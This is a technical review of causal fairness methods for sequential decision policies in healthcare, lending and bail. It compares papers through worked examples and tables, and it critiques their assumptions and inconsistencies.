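The pain example assumes that background factors are additive, so a factor of $+1$ raises the score by one point in either group. Wang and colleagues need this assumption to estimate the lists from data, and they concede that it can be restrictive.

The additive method fails if scores are more spread out in one group than in the other. Suppose that patients with a certain history report pain spread evenly between 2 and 10 in group 0, and between 1 and 5 in group 1. The averages are 6 and 3. For a patient in group 1 who reports 4, the method adds the difference of 3 and gets 7.

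Zhang and colleagues instead match scores by rank within each group. A score of 4 is three quarters of the way up group 1's range, and the score at the same rank in group 0 is 8. For a patient in group 1 who reports the lowest score, 1, the additive method gives 4 and rank matching gives 2.

From the second step onwards, the program ranks each score among the scores that people with the same previous state and action would have. For the counterfactual entry, it uses the previous counterfactual state and the action the person actually received. The method works if each part of the state, and the reward, depends on a single background factor and always rises with it. Additive factors meet this condition, so it is strictly weaker than assuming additivity. It still implies that a person would keep the same rank in the other group, which nobody can observe.

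Neither method covers the home-care example. Need in that example is either present or absent, so it cannot always rise with a background factor and also be more common in one group. The lists would have to rely on the earlier assumption about individuals.

Even with complete lists, the result in that example would not be attractive. Under that assumption, 20% of people in each group have a list that shows need in group 0 but not in group 1. A fair policy has to treat them all alike, so it either visits healthy people in group 1 or leaves people in group 0 without care they need. The method suits PowerED better, because the lower scores of Hispanic American patients there may reflect how they report pain. The research that Wang and colleagues cite even suggests that these patients are more sensitive to pain.

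### Simulated and real patients

Both papers measure unfairness as the share of decisions that would have changed if the person's protected attribute had been different. A score of 0 means perfect fairness.

Wang and colleagues trained policies on simulated data covering 10 steps for 100 to 2,000 people. Their method became fairer with more data. Policies that used the sensitive attribute, or only hid it, were much less fair, and became even less fair as the attribute's influence on states and rewards increased. The method earned less reward than a policy that used the attribute, so a designer who can accept some unfairness could mix the two.

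Zhang and colleagues ran similar 20-step tests in a simulation where background factors were not additive. Matching ranks was fairer than every alternative except choosing at random. The additive method was less fair and earned less reward, and its results varied widely between runs.

The two papers also analysed the same PowerED data, from 207 patients over 12 weeks. The table gives the share of decisions that would change with each attribute.

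| Analysis | Policy | Education | Age | Sex | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Uses the attribute | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| | Hides the attribute | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | Additive method | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Uses the attribute | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| | Hides the attribute | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| | Additive method | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
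| | Matching ranks | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Hiding the attribute removed most of the unfairness in every case except ethnicity in the earlier analysis, where it removed slightly less than half. In the later analysis, matching ranks reduced the remaining unfairness for ethnicity from 17% of decisions to 10%, but for sex it did slightly worse than hiding the attribute. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may be only weakly related to reported pain, so that errors in estimating the counterfactuals added more unfairness than the method removed. In the earlier analysis, the policies that used the attribute tended to favour younger, more educated, male and non-Hispanic patients.

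These figures are estimates, because nobody knows what a patient would have reported as a member of another group. Zhang and colleagues calculated unfairness with counterfactuals from their own method, which may favour that method in the comparison. Wang and colleagues calculated it with a separate model trained on the same patients.

The data provide little evidence about how much reward a policy loses by being fair. Estimated total reward was between 56.5 and 57.5 for every policy in both papers, including one that chose the type of call at random. A fair policy lost almost no reward, but a policy that ignored the patients' condition did about as well. Neither method limits the number of live calls, although saving counsellors' time was one of the study's aims. Zhang and colleagues leave limited resources to future work.

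### Equal improvement

A policy can be counterfactually fair at every step and still help one group more than the other. Lear and Zhang therefore constrain what happens to people over the whole trajectory. They assign a number, the qualification gain, to each move from one state to another, and they require the expected total gain to be the same in both groups:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \text{gain}(x_t, x_{t+1}) \;\Big|\; do(G=1)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \text{gain}(x_t, x_{t+1}) \;\Big|\; do(G=0)\Big] = 0$$

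They call this qualification gain parity. Gains have to add up, so that the total depends only on where a person starts and finishes.

If the gain is the reduction in need, policy A satisfies the requirement after one round of visits, because need fell by 0.3 in each group. But equal gains preserve whatever gap existed at the start. If the authority kept visiting until nobody needed care, the total gains would be 0.6 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1, and the measure would show a disparity just as the groups became equal. Lear and Zhang offer a second version that adds the difference in starting qualifications. This version gives a gap of 0.2 after the first round and 0 once nobody needs care.

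The decomposition uses two hypothetical policies to divide a person's expected gain into three parts. The first policy refuses everyone. Under the second, people move between states as they would under the real policy, but at each step they gain what they would have gained if refused.

A hypothetical borrower gets a loan in the first year only. Without any loans, her score would rise by 0.2 a year. The loan raises her first-year gain to 1.2 and puts her in a better position, so she gains 0.7 in the second year without another loan. Her total gain over the two years is 1.9.

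| Part of the gain | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Refused in both years | $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$ |
| Delayed effect of the policy | Better position, but each gain counted as if refused | $(0.2 + 0.7) - 0.4 = 0.5$ |
| Direct effect of the policy | The rest | $1.9 - 0.9 = 1.0$ |

Subtracting one group's average for each part from the other's divides the disparity in the same way. Lear and Zhang call the environment's part "spurious", although it is a real effect of group membership and would exist even if the bank lent to nobody. (The printed formulas for the other two parts each use the advantaged group's value once where they need the other group's. Taken literally, they would make the direct part equal to the whole disparity.)

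The direct part is related to benefit fairness, which requires that people who would gain equally from a favourable decision have the same chance of receiving one. If the people subject to the policy over time have the same distribution of possible benefits in both groups, benefit fairness reduces the direct part to zero. Otherwise, benefit fairness can conflict with the aim of removing the direct part. In the home-care example, a visit helps a person in need more if they are in group 1 than if they are in group 0, so benefit fairness would let the authority give group 1 priority when visits are scarce.

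Lear and Zhang tested their approach on simulated lending, with repayment rates estimated from two sets of loan data. Penalising the disparity in gains reduced it more than three other learning methods did, and profits stayed fairly competitive. Adding a penalty for violating benefit fairness usually lowered profits, and it reduced the disparity further in one of the three settings. During training, the direct part of the disparity changed much more than the delayed part, so it was easier for the program to correct the immediate effects of loans than their later effects.

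The results depend on how the designer scores a gain. In the experiments, a gain is the increase in the cube of the credit level, because progress is harder near the top. Moving from level 7 to level 8 therefore counts about 24 times as much as moving from level 1 to level 2, and a group that starts low must climb many more levels for an equal gain.

### Long-term fairness and ignoring the attribute

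Lear and Zhang also report a finding from *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models* (Hu, Wu and Zhang, 2024) that meeting the usual short-term fairness requirement can make long-term fairness unattainable. The short-term requirement is that the protected attribute has no direct effect on decisions. The paper defines long-term fairness using a causal graph that covers every time step, and requires that the attribute has no effect on people's later features.

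The home-care example shows how. If the authority ignores group and visits each person in need with probability $v$, the gap in need afterwards is

$$0.6\,(1 - 0.5v) - 0.4\,(1 - 0.75v) = 0.2$$

whatever $v$ is. Visits reduce need by the same amount in both groups, so no policy that ignores group can narrow the gap in one round.

A policy that uses group membership can close the gap, but only by withholding care from group 1. The authority would have to visit everyone in need in group 0 but only a third of those in need in group 1, which leaves need at 30% in both groups. That is worse for group 1 than policy A and no better for group 0. Giving group 0 a more effective kind of visit would be a more useful form of unequal treatment. If those visits ended need five times in six, need would fall to 10% in both groups.

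In *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness*, Gumucio and Zhang (2026) leave the decision rule unchanged and help people meet it, for instance through training courses for job seekers. Their program, SCARF, plans each person's help over several steps within a total budget. They prove that under certain conditions, including diminishing returns, spreading help over time is never worse than saving it all for the last step. For home care, their approach could mean keeping policy A and offering group 0 physiotherapy that makes visits more effective. Decisions about visits would still ignore group, but the offer of physiotherapy would depend on it.

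The conflict can also ease over time. If the authority repeats policy A and no one else starts to need care, the gap falls to 12.5 percentage points after the second round and to less than 2 after the fifth.

### The price of fairness in one step and in many

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, study how the cost of fairness depends on the horizon. Their model follows that of Liu and colleagues. A policy is fair if the groups' average scores differ by at most $\alpha$ afterwards. The price of fairness is the largest share of utility that a decision-maker could lose by having to be fair:

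$$\text{PoF} = \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{utility of the best fair policy}}{\text{utility of the best policy}}\right)$$

where the maximum is over all cases the model allows.

In one step, the fairness constraint can take away nearly all of the bank's profit. In a simplified version of the proof, two groups start with almost the same average score. Everyone in group 1 repays, and half of group 0 does. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 and raises the borrower's score by 1, while a default loses the bank 1 and lowers the score by 1. Lending to group 0 brings no profit and leaves its average score unchanged, while every loan to group 1 is profitable but widens the gap. If the gap can be at most $\alpha = 0.05$, the bank can lend to only about 5% of group 1, and it loses about 95% of its profit.

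The bank can lose just as much of its profit when the groups are nearly identical. Suppose that 99% of each group are people nobody would lend to, and the remaining 1% are as in the example. Lending to all the reliable borrowers then raises group 1's average by only 0.01, so the limit has to be much tighter, about 0.0005, to cost the bank 95% of its profit. Both examples also require a sharp jump in repayment between people with almost equal scores. They are worst cases and do not show how much profit a fairness limit usually costs.

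Over many steps, the bank can recover what it spends. Jabbari and Wang distinguish applicants by whether a loan is expected to make a profit and whether it is expected to raise the applicant's score. In the lending example at the start of this section, the bank expects to lose money at first on applicants who repay 70% of the time, but their scores should rise until lending to them is profitable. A policy that keeps lending to such people in both groups eventually brings most of them to the top score. The gap between the groups narrows, and the early losses become small compared with later profits.

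Jabbari and Wang prove two versions of this result, each of which holds with probability at least 99%. In the first, the price of fairness approaches a small number as the horizon grows. In the second, the lender observes several outcomes for each person before updating that person's score, and the price of fairness is exactly zero.

The result depends largely on the assumptions. The first version assumes that everyone whose score a loan is expected to raise is very unlikely to default. If that chance were at most 1%, lending to such a person would lose money on average only if a default cost more than 99 times what a repaid loan earns. The bank in the earlier example loses only four times as much, so it would expect to profit from every such loan and would have nobody left to invest in.

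The limit $\alpha$ also has to be loose enough to allow for people whom the policy never selects. In the lending example, 60% of the smaller group should not get loans because their scores would probably fall. If these people have a score of 500, the theorem applies only when $\alpha$ is above $0.6 \times 500 = 300$ points. The second version rules out such people by assuming that selection is expected to raise everybody's score.

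A simulation suggests that the pattern can hold under weaker assumptions. Jabbari and Wang followed a million simulated people for 100 steps, with chances of success that did not meet all the conditions of the first theorem. The investment policy produced a smaller gap than the policy that maximised immediate profit. It also earned more in total than that policy and two others that enforced fairness at every step. The lender has to be able to bear the initial losses, and the model sets no limit on how many people the lender can select.

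The investment policy can ignore group because, in this model, success depends only on a person's score. Deng and colleagues would call these dynamics fair. Allowing more time helps less in the home-care example, where visits work less well for group 0. If one in ten healthy people in each group came to need care at every step, the share needing care under policy A would settle at about 17% in group 0 and 12% in group 1, so the gap would never close.

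## Estimating and enforcing causal constraints

To use a causal constraint, an authority has to calculate the effect that the constraint limits and then find a policy that stays within the limit. The calculation can fail even with perfect records, because different causal models can produce the same data.

### Two models with the same data

In the home-care example, 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 need care. Suppose each person's background factor $U$ is a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Here are two models of how it produces need:

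| | Needs care in group 0 if | Needs care in group 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $U < 0.6$ | $U < 0.4$ |
| Model 2 | $U < 0.6$ | $U \ge 0.6$ |

Both models give the same percentages, so no amount of data on group and need can distinguish them. Under policy A, which visits exactly those in need, changing a person's group changes the decision in model 1 only for the 20% of people whose $U$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. In model 2 it changes the decision for everyone, because each person needs care in one group but not in the other.

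Sometimes the models disagree about whether a policy is fair. The policy in an earlier example visits people in group 0 who need care and people in group 1 who do not. In model 1, changing people's group changes the decision for 80% of them. In model 2, everyone with $U < 0.6$ gets a visit regardless of group and nobody else does, so the policy is perfectly counterfactually fair.

Group averages do not have this problem. Policy A has a total effect of $-0.2$ and a direct effect of zero in both models, because both effects depend only on how common need is in each group. The assumption that earlier sections made about individuals amounts to choosing model 1.

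An auditor who does not want to choose a model can calculate bounds. Let $q$ be the share of people who would need care whichever group they were in, which can range from 0 to 0.4. Then a share $0.6 - q$ would need care only if they were in group 0, and a share $0.4 - q$ only if they were in group 1. Under policy A, group therefore changes the decision for a share $1 - 2q$ of people, which is between 20% and 100%, so the auditor can conclude without knowing $q$ that policy A is not counterfactually fair. For the other policy the share is $2q$, which is between 0 and 80%, so the auditor cannot tell whether that policy is counterfactually fair.

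Wu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general method. They sort people by how a variable would respond to each combination of values of its causes. Need has four such types: people who would have it in either group, in neither, only in group 0, or only in group 1. A linear program then searches all mixtures of types that reproduce the data and finds the smallest and largest possible effect. The policy is fair if the whole interval between these bounds lies within the tolerance $\pm\tau$, and unfair if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise, the data are not enough to determine whether the policy is fair. The method needs a causal graph but no assumption about the form of the equations. It can become computationally demanding, since a yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes already has 256 types.

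### Hidden common causes

Averages also become uncertain when something unrecorded influences both a person's group and the decision. In the earlier religion example, place of residence influenced both, but the authority had recorded it. Without those records, an auditor of policy B would see only two equal visit rates of 50% and miss the effect of religion.

The auditor could still calculate bounds on the total effect. Half the population is in group 1, and half of them get visits. If everyone were in group 1, the decisions for this half would stay the same and the decisions for the other half could be anything, so the overall rate would be between 25% and 75%. The same holds for group 0, so the total effect lies between $-0.5$ and $+0.5$. For a yes-or-no decision, this kind of interval always has a width of 1 and contains zero. The auditor can therefore never prove from records of group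 and decision alone that group has an effect, unless they assume something about the hidden causes.

Wu and colleagues found equally wide intervals for individual effects in a simulation with a hidden common cause. For one kind of person, the true effect was 0.15 and the interval ran from $-0.45$ to $0.55$. When they removed the hidden cause, the interval for one average effect shrank and ran from 0.177 to 0.184, but the intervals for individual effects were still 0.06 to 0.42 wide.

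When there are hidden common causes, Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest using Wu and colleagues' upper bound as an estimate. The upper bound alone can mislead, because the effect could be larger in the negative direction. For example, one of the simulated intervals ran from $-0.56$ to $0.44$. A cautious designer would have to limit both the upper and lower bounds.

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) applied a related method to COMPAS. Their program draws many causal models that fit the data and reports the range containing 95% of the resulting effects. This range is usually narrower than the worst-case range, but it partly reflects the weights the program gives to models that fit the data equally well.

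In Rho and colleagues' data, African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high COMPAS risk score. The causal graph, which an algorithm inferred using some background assumptions, has no causal path from race to the score. Under this graph, COMPAS is therefore counterfactually fair with respect to race, and the whole gap comes from hidden common causes, perhaps including where people live. Rho and colleagues argue that the gap should still count as unfair. They also describe it as how much a person's chance of a high score would rise if that person had been African-American. This is wrong, because changing a person's race in their graph doesn't change that person's score.

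*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) uses a different graph for the same data, assuming that race affects prior convictions, which then affect decisions. The conclusion about race depends more on the choice of graph than on the method of calculating bounds.

The COMPAS data often left the direction of an effect unclear for age and sex. The effect of sex through charges and prior convictions was between $-0.06$ and $+0.17$. For age, the interval for the part of the gap due to common causes was 42 percentage points wide.

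### Outcomes of people who were refused

Some fairness measures depend on outcomes that can be observed only after a favourable decision, such as whether a borrower repays. These outcomes are called selective labels.

Equality of opportunity cannot be measured from accepted applicants alone. Suppose 100 applicants in each group would repay, and the bank lends to 80 of them in group 0 and 20 in group 1. Equality of opportunity compares these rates, so the gap is 60 percentage points. But an auditor who looks only at people who got loans and repaid them will find an acceptance rate of 100% in both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap measured this way is always zero, whatever the true gap.

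They fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, which brings a different error. If the aim is for the groups to have equal shares of qualified people, the measured gap is

$$\tilde\Delta = \Delta + (r_1 \epsilon_1 - r_0 \epsilon_0)$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap, $r_g$ is the share of group $g$ that the policy refuses, and $\epsilon_g$ is the average amount by which the predictions overstate the qualifications of those people. Suppose the bank refuses half of group 1 and overstates their qualifications by 20 percentage points, but makes no error on average for group 0. The measured gap is then 10 points too high. If group 1 is really 10 points behind, the groups will look equal. A program that minimises the measured gap could learn to exploit such errors instead of reducing the true gap.

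The true gap stays below a limit $\omega$ if the measured gap and the error term are both below $\omega/2$. The error concerns people whose outcomes nobody has seen, so Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from similar people whom earlier policies accepted. This works only if earlier policies had some chance of accepting every kind of person the policy may refuse. A lender must therefore sometimes lend to people it expects to lose money on, and a court would have to release some defendants it considers dangerous.

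Their learning program, SELLF, rewards decisions that keep accepted and refused people similar enough for these estimates to be reliable. They tested it in three simulations with starting populations based on real data and simple rules for how people change. The gap, which had a limit of 0.05, was in equality of opportunity for lending, accuracy of decisions for bail, and qualifications for school admission. The table compares SELLF with a program that maximises reward and with two versions of POCAR, an earlier fairness method.

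| Program | Lending: gap | Lending: profit | Bail: gap | School: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward | 0.38 | 625 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| POCAR, outcomes of accepted people only | 0.37 | 627 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| POCAR, everyone's outcomes | 0.05 | 157 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

(The paper's text gives SELLF's lending gap as 0.05. The profits leave out the 1,000 units that each program started with.)

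In lending, POCAR was hardly fairer than the profit-maximising program when POCAR was given only accepted people's outcomes. SELLF did at least as well as the version of POCAR given all the data, but it lost about three fifths of the possible profit. This loss looks much smaller in the paper's totals because they include the starting 1,000 units. No program met the limit in the school simulation, where the gap depended mostly on students' initial qualifications.

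### Constraints on a single decision

Once the causal effects are known, enforcing a constraint on one decision is fairly easy. Let $v_{gn}$ be the probability of a visit for a person in group $g$ whose need is $n$. In model 1, two thirds of the people in group 0 who need care would also need it in group 1. For them, counterfactual fairness requires

$$v_{01} = \tfrac{2}{3} v_{11} + \tfrac{1}{3} v_{10}$$

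This equation is linear in the policy's probabilities, so a linear program can include it as a constraint. In model 2, the equation would be $v_{01} = v_{10}$. Solving the program cannot show which model is right, because the coefficients are inputs.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that a single linear program can enforce counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness, counterfactual equalized odds or conditional principal fairness, if the population has finitely many kinds of people and the relevant distributions are known. The size of the program grows linearly with the number of kinds. Counterfactual predictive parity needs a series of linear programs, because it concerns a share of the people refused, and the policy determines how many people are refused.

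### Costs that depend on the policy

A constrained MDP needs costs that do not depend on the policy. The gap in visit rates between two groups meets this condition because each visit has a fixed cost of $+2$ or $-2$.

With one decision, the direct effect of group on visits can also be written as an expected cost. A visit has a cost of $-2$ in group 0. In group 1, its cost is 3 if the person needs care and $\tfrac{4}{3}$ if not. These costs weight visits in group 1 as if need were as common there as in group 0. Under policy B, the average cost per person is $\tfrac{1}{6}$, which equals the direct effect calculated earlier.

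The same weights fail in a second round. In the earlier two-step example, visiting everyone in need reduced need to 30% in group 0 and 10% in group 1, so a second-round visit to someone in need in group 1 must cost $0.3/(0.5 \times 0.1) = 6$. If the authority had visited nobody in the first round, need would still be 60% and 40%, and the same visit would have to cost 3. A fixed cost function cannot assign both values, because the right cost depends on how the policy treated other people earlier.

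A similar problem arises when a constraint compares rates among people who reach some later state, such as needing a second visit. The policy affects how many people reach that state, so each group's rate is a ratio of two quantities that both depend on the policy. The constraint limits the difference between the two groups' ratios.

Choosing at random between two policies that each meet such a constraint can violate it. Suppose one policy leaves 60 people in group 0 and 20 in group 1 needing a second visit, and visits them all. Another leaves 20 people in group 0 and 60 in group 1 needing one, and visits none of them. Each policy treats the groups equally. If the authority tosses a coin to choose between them, group 0 can expect 30 visits for 40 people in need, a rate of 75%, and group 1 can expect 10 visits for 40 people, a rate of 25%. With ordinary costs, a random choice between two policies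 that meet a limit always meets it too, and linear programming relies on this property.

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, nevertheless argue for a difference of ratios. In their example, a bank first refuses one applicant from the blue group and 100 from the red group, then accepts 100 blue applicants and one red applicant. The two groups' acceptance rates are equal at each step, so only the ratio of total loans to total applicants shows that the bank accepted 99% of blue applicants and 1% of red ones over the whole period.

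ELBERT-PO learns by making small changes to the policy. The quotient rule gives the effect of each change on each group's rate, using only quantities that ordinary learning methods can estimate. The program penalises the squared gap between these rates but does not enforce a limit on it.

When the model is known, a planner can enforce the limit exactly. Let $L_g(\pi)$ be the expected total number of loans to group $g$ and $M_g(\pi)$ the expected total number of applicants. The two rates differ by at most $\delta$ exactly when there is some number $k$ for which

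$$k\, M_g(\pi) \le L_g(\pi) \le (k + \delta)\, M_g(\pi)$$

in both groups. For any given $k$, these are ordinary linear constraints. The planner can solve a linear program for each of many values of $k$ between 0 and 1 and keep the best policy.

### Constrained policy optimisation

For problems too large for linear programming, Balakrishnan and colleagues rely on a learning method from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. The policy is typically a neural network, and each update has three steps:

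1. Run the current policy and record the rewards and costs.
2. Use these records to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect total reward and cost.
3. Choose the change with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost within its threshold and stays close to the current policy.

The third step limits the average distance between the old and new policies to a number $\delta$. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is then at most

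$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $d$ is the threshold and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy could cause in any state by acting differently for one step. If $\delta = 0.01$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the cost may exceed the threshold by about 1.3. If $\gamma = 0.99$, it may do so by 140. With costs of at most 1 per step, the total could never exceed 100 anyway, so the guarantee is empty in that case.

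The guarantee also applies to an idealised update, which programs only approximate. According to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), the approximation errors force the method to take extra steps to recover from constraint violations, and these steps do not always work well in practice.

Costs that depend on the policy cause a further error. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the estimates in the second step have the correct value and slope at the current policy, so they are accurate for small changes. This fails if the cost function itself changes with the policy. In the home-care example, the solver would treat the cost of a second-round visit as fixed during an update, although more first-round visits would raise it from 3 towards 6.

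Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their costs can depend on the policy, although their solver assumes that they do not. They report that the solver still performed well in their case studies, and they suggest developing a dedicated one. But those studies hardly test the solver on costs that depend on the policy. The two with causal constraints each involve a single decision, for which the weights are fixed, and the one with ten steps limits the difference between two people's benefits, which involves no causal effect. The single-step healthcare simulation has only eight kinds of people, so a linear program could have found the best policy directly.

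### Constraining the policy or altering the data

Nabi and colleagues first alter the statistical model of the population to remove the unfair effects, keeping the altered distribution as close as possible to the original. They then look for the best policy in this "fair world".

One method divides the causal paths from a sensitive attribute, such as race, into fair and unfair ones. Fair paths pass through chosen intermediate variables, such as prior convictions. The method removes effects along the unfair paths by altering the modeled distribution of the attribute and how the intermediate variables depend on it. Real people's data still come from the unaltered distribution, so the policy must not use their actual values of these variables. Instead, it averages over the possible values or uses random draws from the altered model.

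This can throw away important information. If need is the intermediate variable in the home-care example, the authority is not allowed to use a person's actual need, even though effects through need count as fair. With no other information, it can only give everyone the same chance of a visit. In a simulation with two decisions, the fair policies scored 6.1 and 6.3, depending on the learning method, compared with 7.2 and 7.6 for unconstrained ones. The policy that generated the data scored 4.8.

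Balakrishnan and colleagues object that this approach may not produce fairness in the actual world. They estimate the total effect of gender on a decision by weighting each record by the inverse of the probability of that person's gender. The only distribution in this estimate is the share of men and women, so they conclude that the method can alter only that share. Changing that share would not help. In the home-care example, policy A would still visit 60% of group 0 and 40% of the other group even if group 0 made up 90% of the population.

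The objection would apply to a method that altered only the shares of the groups. In the original paper, Nabi and colleagues also alter the distribution of the intermediate variables, and their estimates include that change. If they made need equally common in both groups, the total effect of group under policy A would disappear from the altered model. The objection also leaves out the rule that the policy may not use people's actual attributes.

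The broader worry about the actual world is justified, though. Nabi and colleagues prove their guarantee for the altered distribution, and they describe converting real cases into their fair versions as an open problem. They also state that the guarantee holds for any policy, but their proof assumes that people's average outcomes, given their attributes, are the same as when the method altered the model, and a new policy can change those averages.

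The home-care example shows how the guarantee can fail. Suppose the authority has never visited anyone, but knows from a trial that a visit ends need half the time in group 0 and three quarters of the time in group 1. Without visits, group affects later need only through present need, which is a fair path, so the method changes nothing. The authority then decides to visit everyone, which requires no information about group or need. Need in group 0 falls to 30%, but it would fall to 15% if visits worked as they do in group 1. Group now has a direct effect of $-0.15$ on later need, although the theorem implies it should be zero.

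SCALES constrains the policy under the actual distribution of people rather than that of an altered world. An authority can then use information about need whenever the chosen principle allows it. The resulting policy is fair in the actual world only if the causal model is correct and the solver finds a policy that satisfies the constraints.

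## What policies look like once they satisfy the constraints

A solver returns the highest-scoring policy that the constraints permit, which may not be the one intended by the official who wrote them. In their first case study, Balakrishnan and colleagues applied five causal principles to the one-step healthcare simulation, where the unconstrained policy favoured men. Most of the principles led the government to refuse everyone. Group fairness of outcomes instead narrowed the gap in benefit but reduced the reward by about 20%, as mentioned earlier. The paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about which principles did not lead to refusing everyone.

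### Why equal treatment can mean no subsidies

An invented example shows how a constraint can have this effect. Half of citizens are women. A subsidy is worth 1 more than it costs if it goes to a man, and 2 less than it costs if it goes to a woman, because women's care is more expensive. If the government subsidises a share $p_m$ of men and $p_w$ of women, the reward per citizen is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} p_m - p_w$$

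Without a constraint, the government subsidises all the men and none of the women, and the reward is 0.5. If the shares of men and women who are subsidised, $p_m$ and $p_w$, may differ by at most $\tau$, the best policy is $p_m = \tau$ and $p_w = 0$. Tightening the threshold therefore takes subsidies away from men without giving any to women, and at $\tau = 0$ nobody is subsidised.

The result depends on the costs. If a subsidy for a woman cost only 0.5 more than it was worth, giving everyone the same chance $p$ of a subsidy would bring a reward of $0.25p$, so the best fair policy would subsidise everybody.

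Refusing everyone a subsidy satisfies every limit on how gender affects the decision, because the decision never varies. But it does not generally satisfy a limit on outcomes. If men and women benefit differently when nobody has a subsidy, the government has to give some subsidies to narrow the gap.

However, the equations printed in the SCALES paper do not reproduce the study. They make refusing a subsidy at least as good as granting it for every kind of citizen, so a government with no fairness constraint could refuse everyone without loss and would have no reason to favour men. The simulation presumably used other equations or settings. According to the repository page, the final version of the code will be available "very soon", and one of the authors is taking questions in the meantime. Without the code, readers cannot check the 20% figure or find out which principles led to refusal.

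### The levelling-down objection

A policy levels down if it achieves equality by making the better-off worse off without making anyone better off. The philosopher Derek Parfit used such cases against the view that inequality is bad in itself. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be good in at least one respect, even when some people lose and nobody gains. Blinding everyone who can see would remove an inequality between them and the blind, and critics of egalitarianism find nothing good in that.

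The subsidy example comes close to pure levelling down. When the threshold reaches zero, every man loses a subsidy and no woman gains one. The government saves money, but the savings are worth less than the benefits that men lose.

Egalitarians such as Larry Temkin reply that equality is only one of several things that matter. Levelling down can be better in one respect but much worse overall, so nobody who values equality has to recommend it. Temkin also disputes the objection's assumption that a situation cannot be worse in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. Many people think it unjust if the cruel prosper more than the kind, even where changing this would help no one. Other egalitarians care less about the size of a gap than about how a state treats its citizens. In their view, ending a programme that serves only men can remove an insult to women even if no woman gets any care.

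Temkin's reply defends equality as a value, but it does not defend a constraint with a threshold of zero, which puts equality ahead of any amount of welfare. Somebody who weighs equality against welfare would subtract a multiple $k$ of the gap from the reward:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} p_m - p_w - k\,|p_m - p_w|$$

The best policy still subsidises every man and no women when $k$ is below 0.5, and refuses everyone when $k$ is above 0.5. Weighing the two values therefore does not rule out levelling down, and the designer has to choose $k$.

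A designer who wants to rule it out can add a constraint that the government must subsidise, say, half the population. Under equal treatment, half the men and half the women then receive subsidies, and the reward is $-0.25$ instead of 0.5.

### Detention decisions in the COMPAS data

In the third case study in SCALES, which used real records, all three constraints reduced the racial gap in detention rates, and hiding race from the policy reduced reward the most. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that removing the protected attribute may not be the best way to make a policy fair.

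The meaning of a loss of reward in such data depends on how the records were produced. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that black and white Americans who commit the same offence are often arrested and convicted at different rates, especially for minor crimes such as drug use. They call this label bias. Suppose that 40% of defendants in each of two groups would reoffend, but the police arrest half of the reoffenders in one group and three quarters in the other. The records then show reoffending rates of 20% and 30%. A policy that detains more people from the second group will score better against these records, although it prevents no more crime. Hiding group membership from the policy would appear to lower reward, even though it only removed an error.

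Corbett-Davies and Goel note that practitioners often predict arrests for violent crime instead, since researchers believe these arrests are less prone to such bias. But the problem has no easy solution, because people can usually observe only arrests and convictions.

Hiding an attribute can also hurt the group it is meant to protect by making decisions less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of women, who usually pose a lower risk of later violence than men with comparable records. A risk score that ignores sex can therefore overestimate women's risk and encourage judges to treat them too harshly. For this reason, some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, have adopted separate tools for women and men.

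The COMPAS study shows that the three constraints lead to different policies, but it cannot establish how much those policies would reduce public safety. The problems of selective labels and disputed causal graphs, explained in the previous section, also apply here.

### A simulated college

Nilforoshan and colleagues make a more general argument against causal constraints. They simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that can admit half of them and sees only their race and test score. One third belong to a target group, $G=1$, which has had fewer educational opportunities. The equations for opportunities $E$, preparation $M$ and test score $T$ are

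$$E = 1 - G + U_E, \qquad M = E + U_M, \qquad T = 50 + 4E + 4M + EM + 7U_T$$

where the background factors are independent and have a standard normal distribution. These numbers give an average score of 60 in group 0 and 51 in group 1. An applicant with preparation of 0 has a 50% chance of graduating if this college admits them and a 38% chance, at some other college, if it does not.

The college values an applicant with record $x$ at

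$$u(x) = P(\text{graduates if admitted} \mid x) + \lambda\, G$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the weight it puts on diversity. The researchers set $\lambda$ to one quarter and computed the best policy under each of five causal definitions: counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness, counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness and counterfactual predictive parity. For every one of them, some unconstrained policy produced more graduates and also admitted more people from the target group. Under counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, the best policy was a lottery that gave every applicant a 50% chance.

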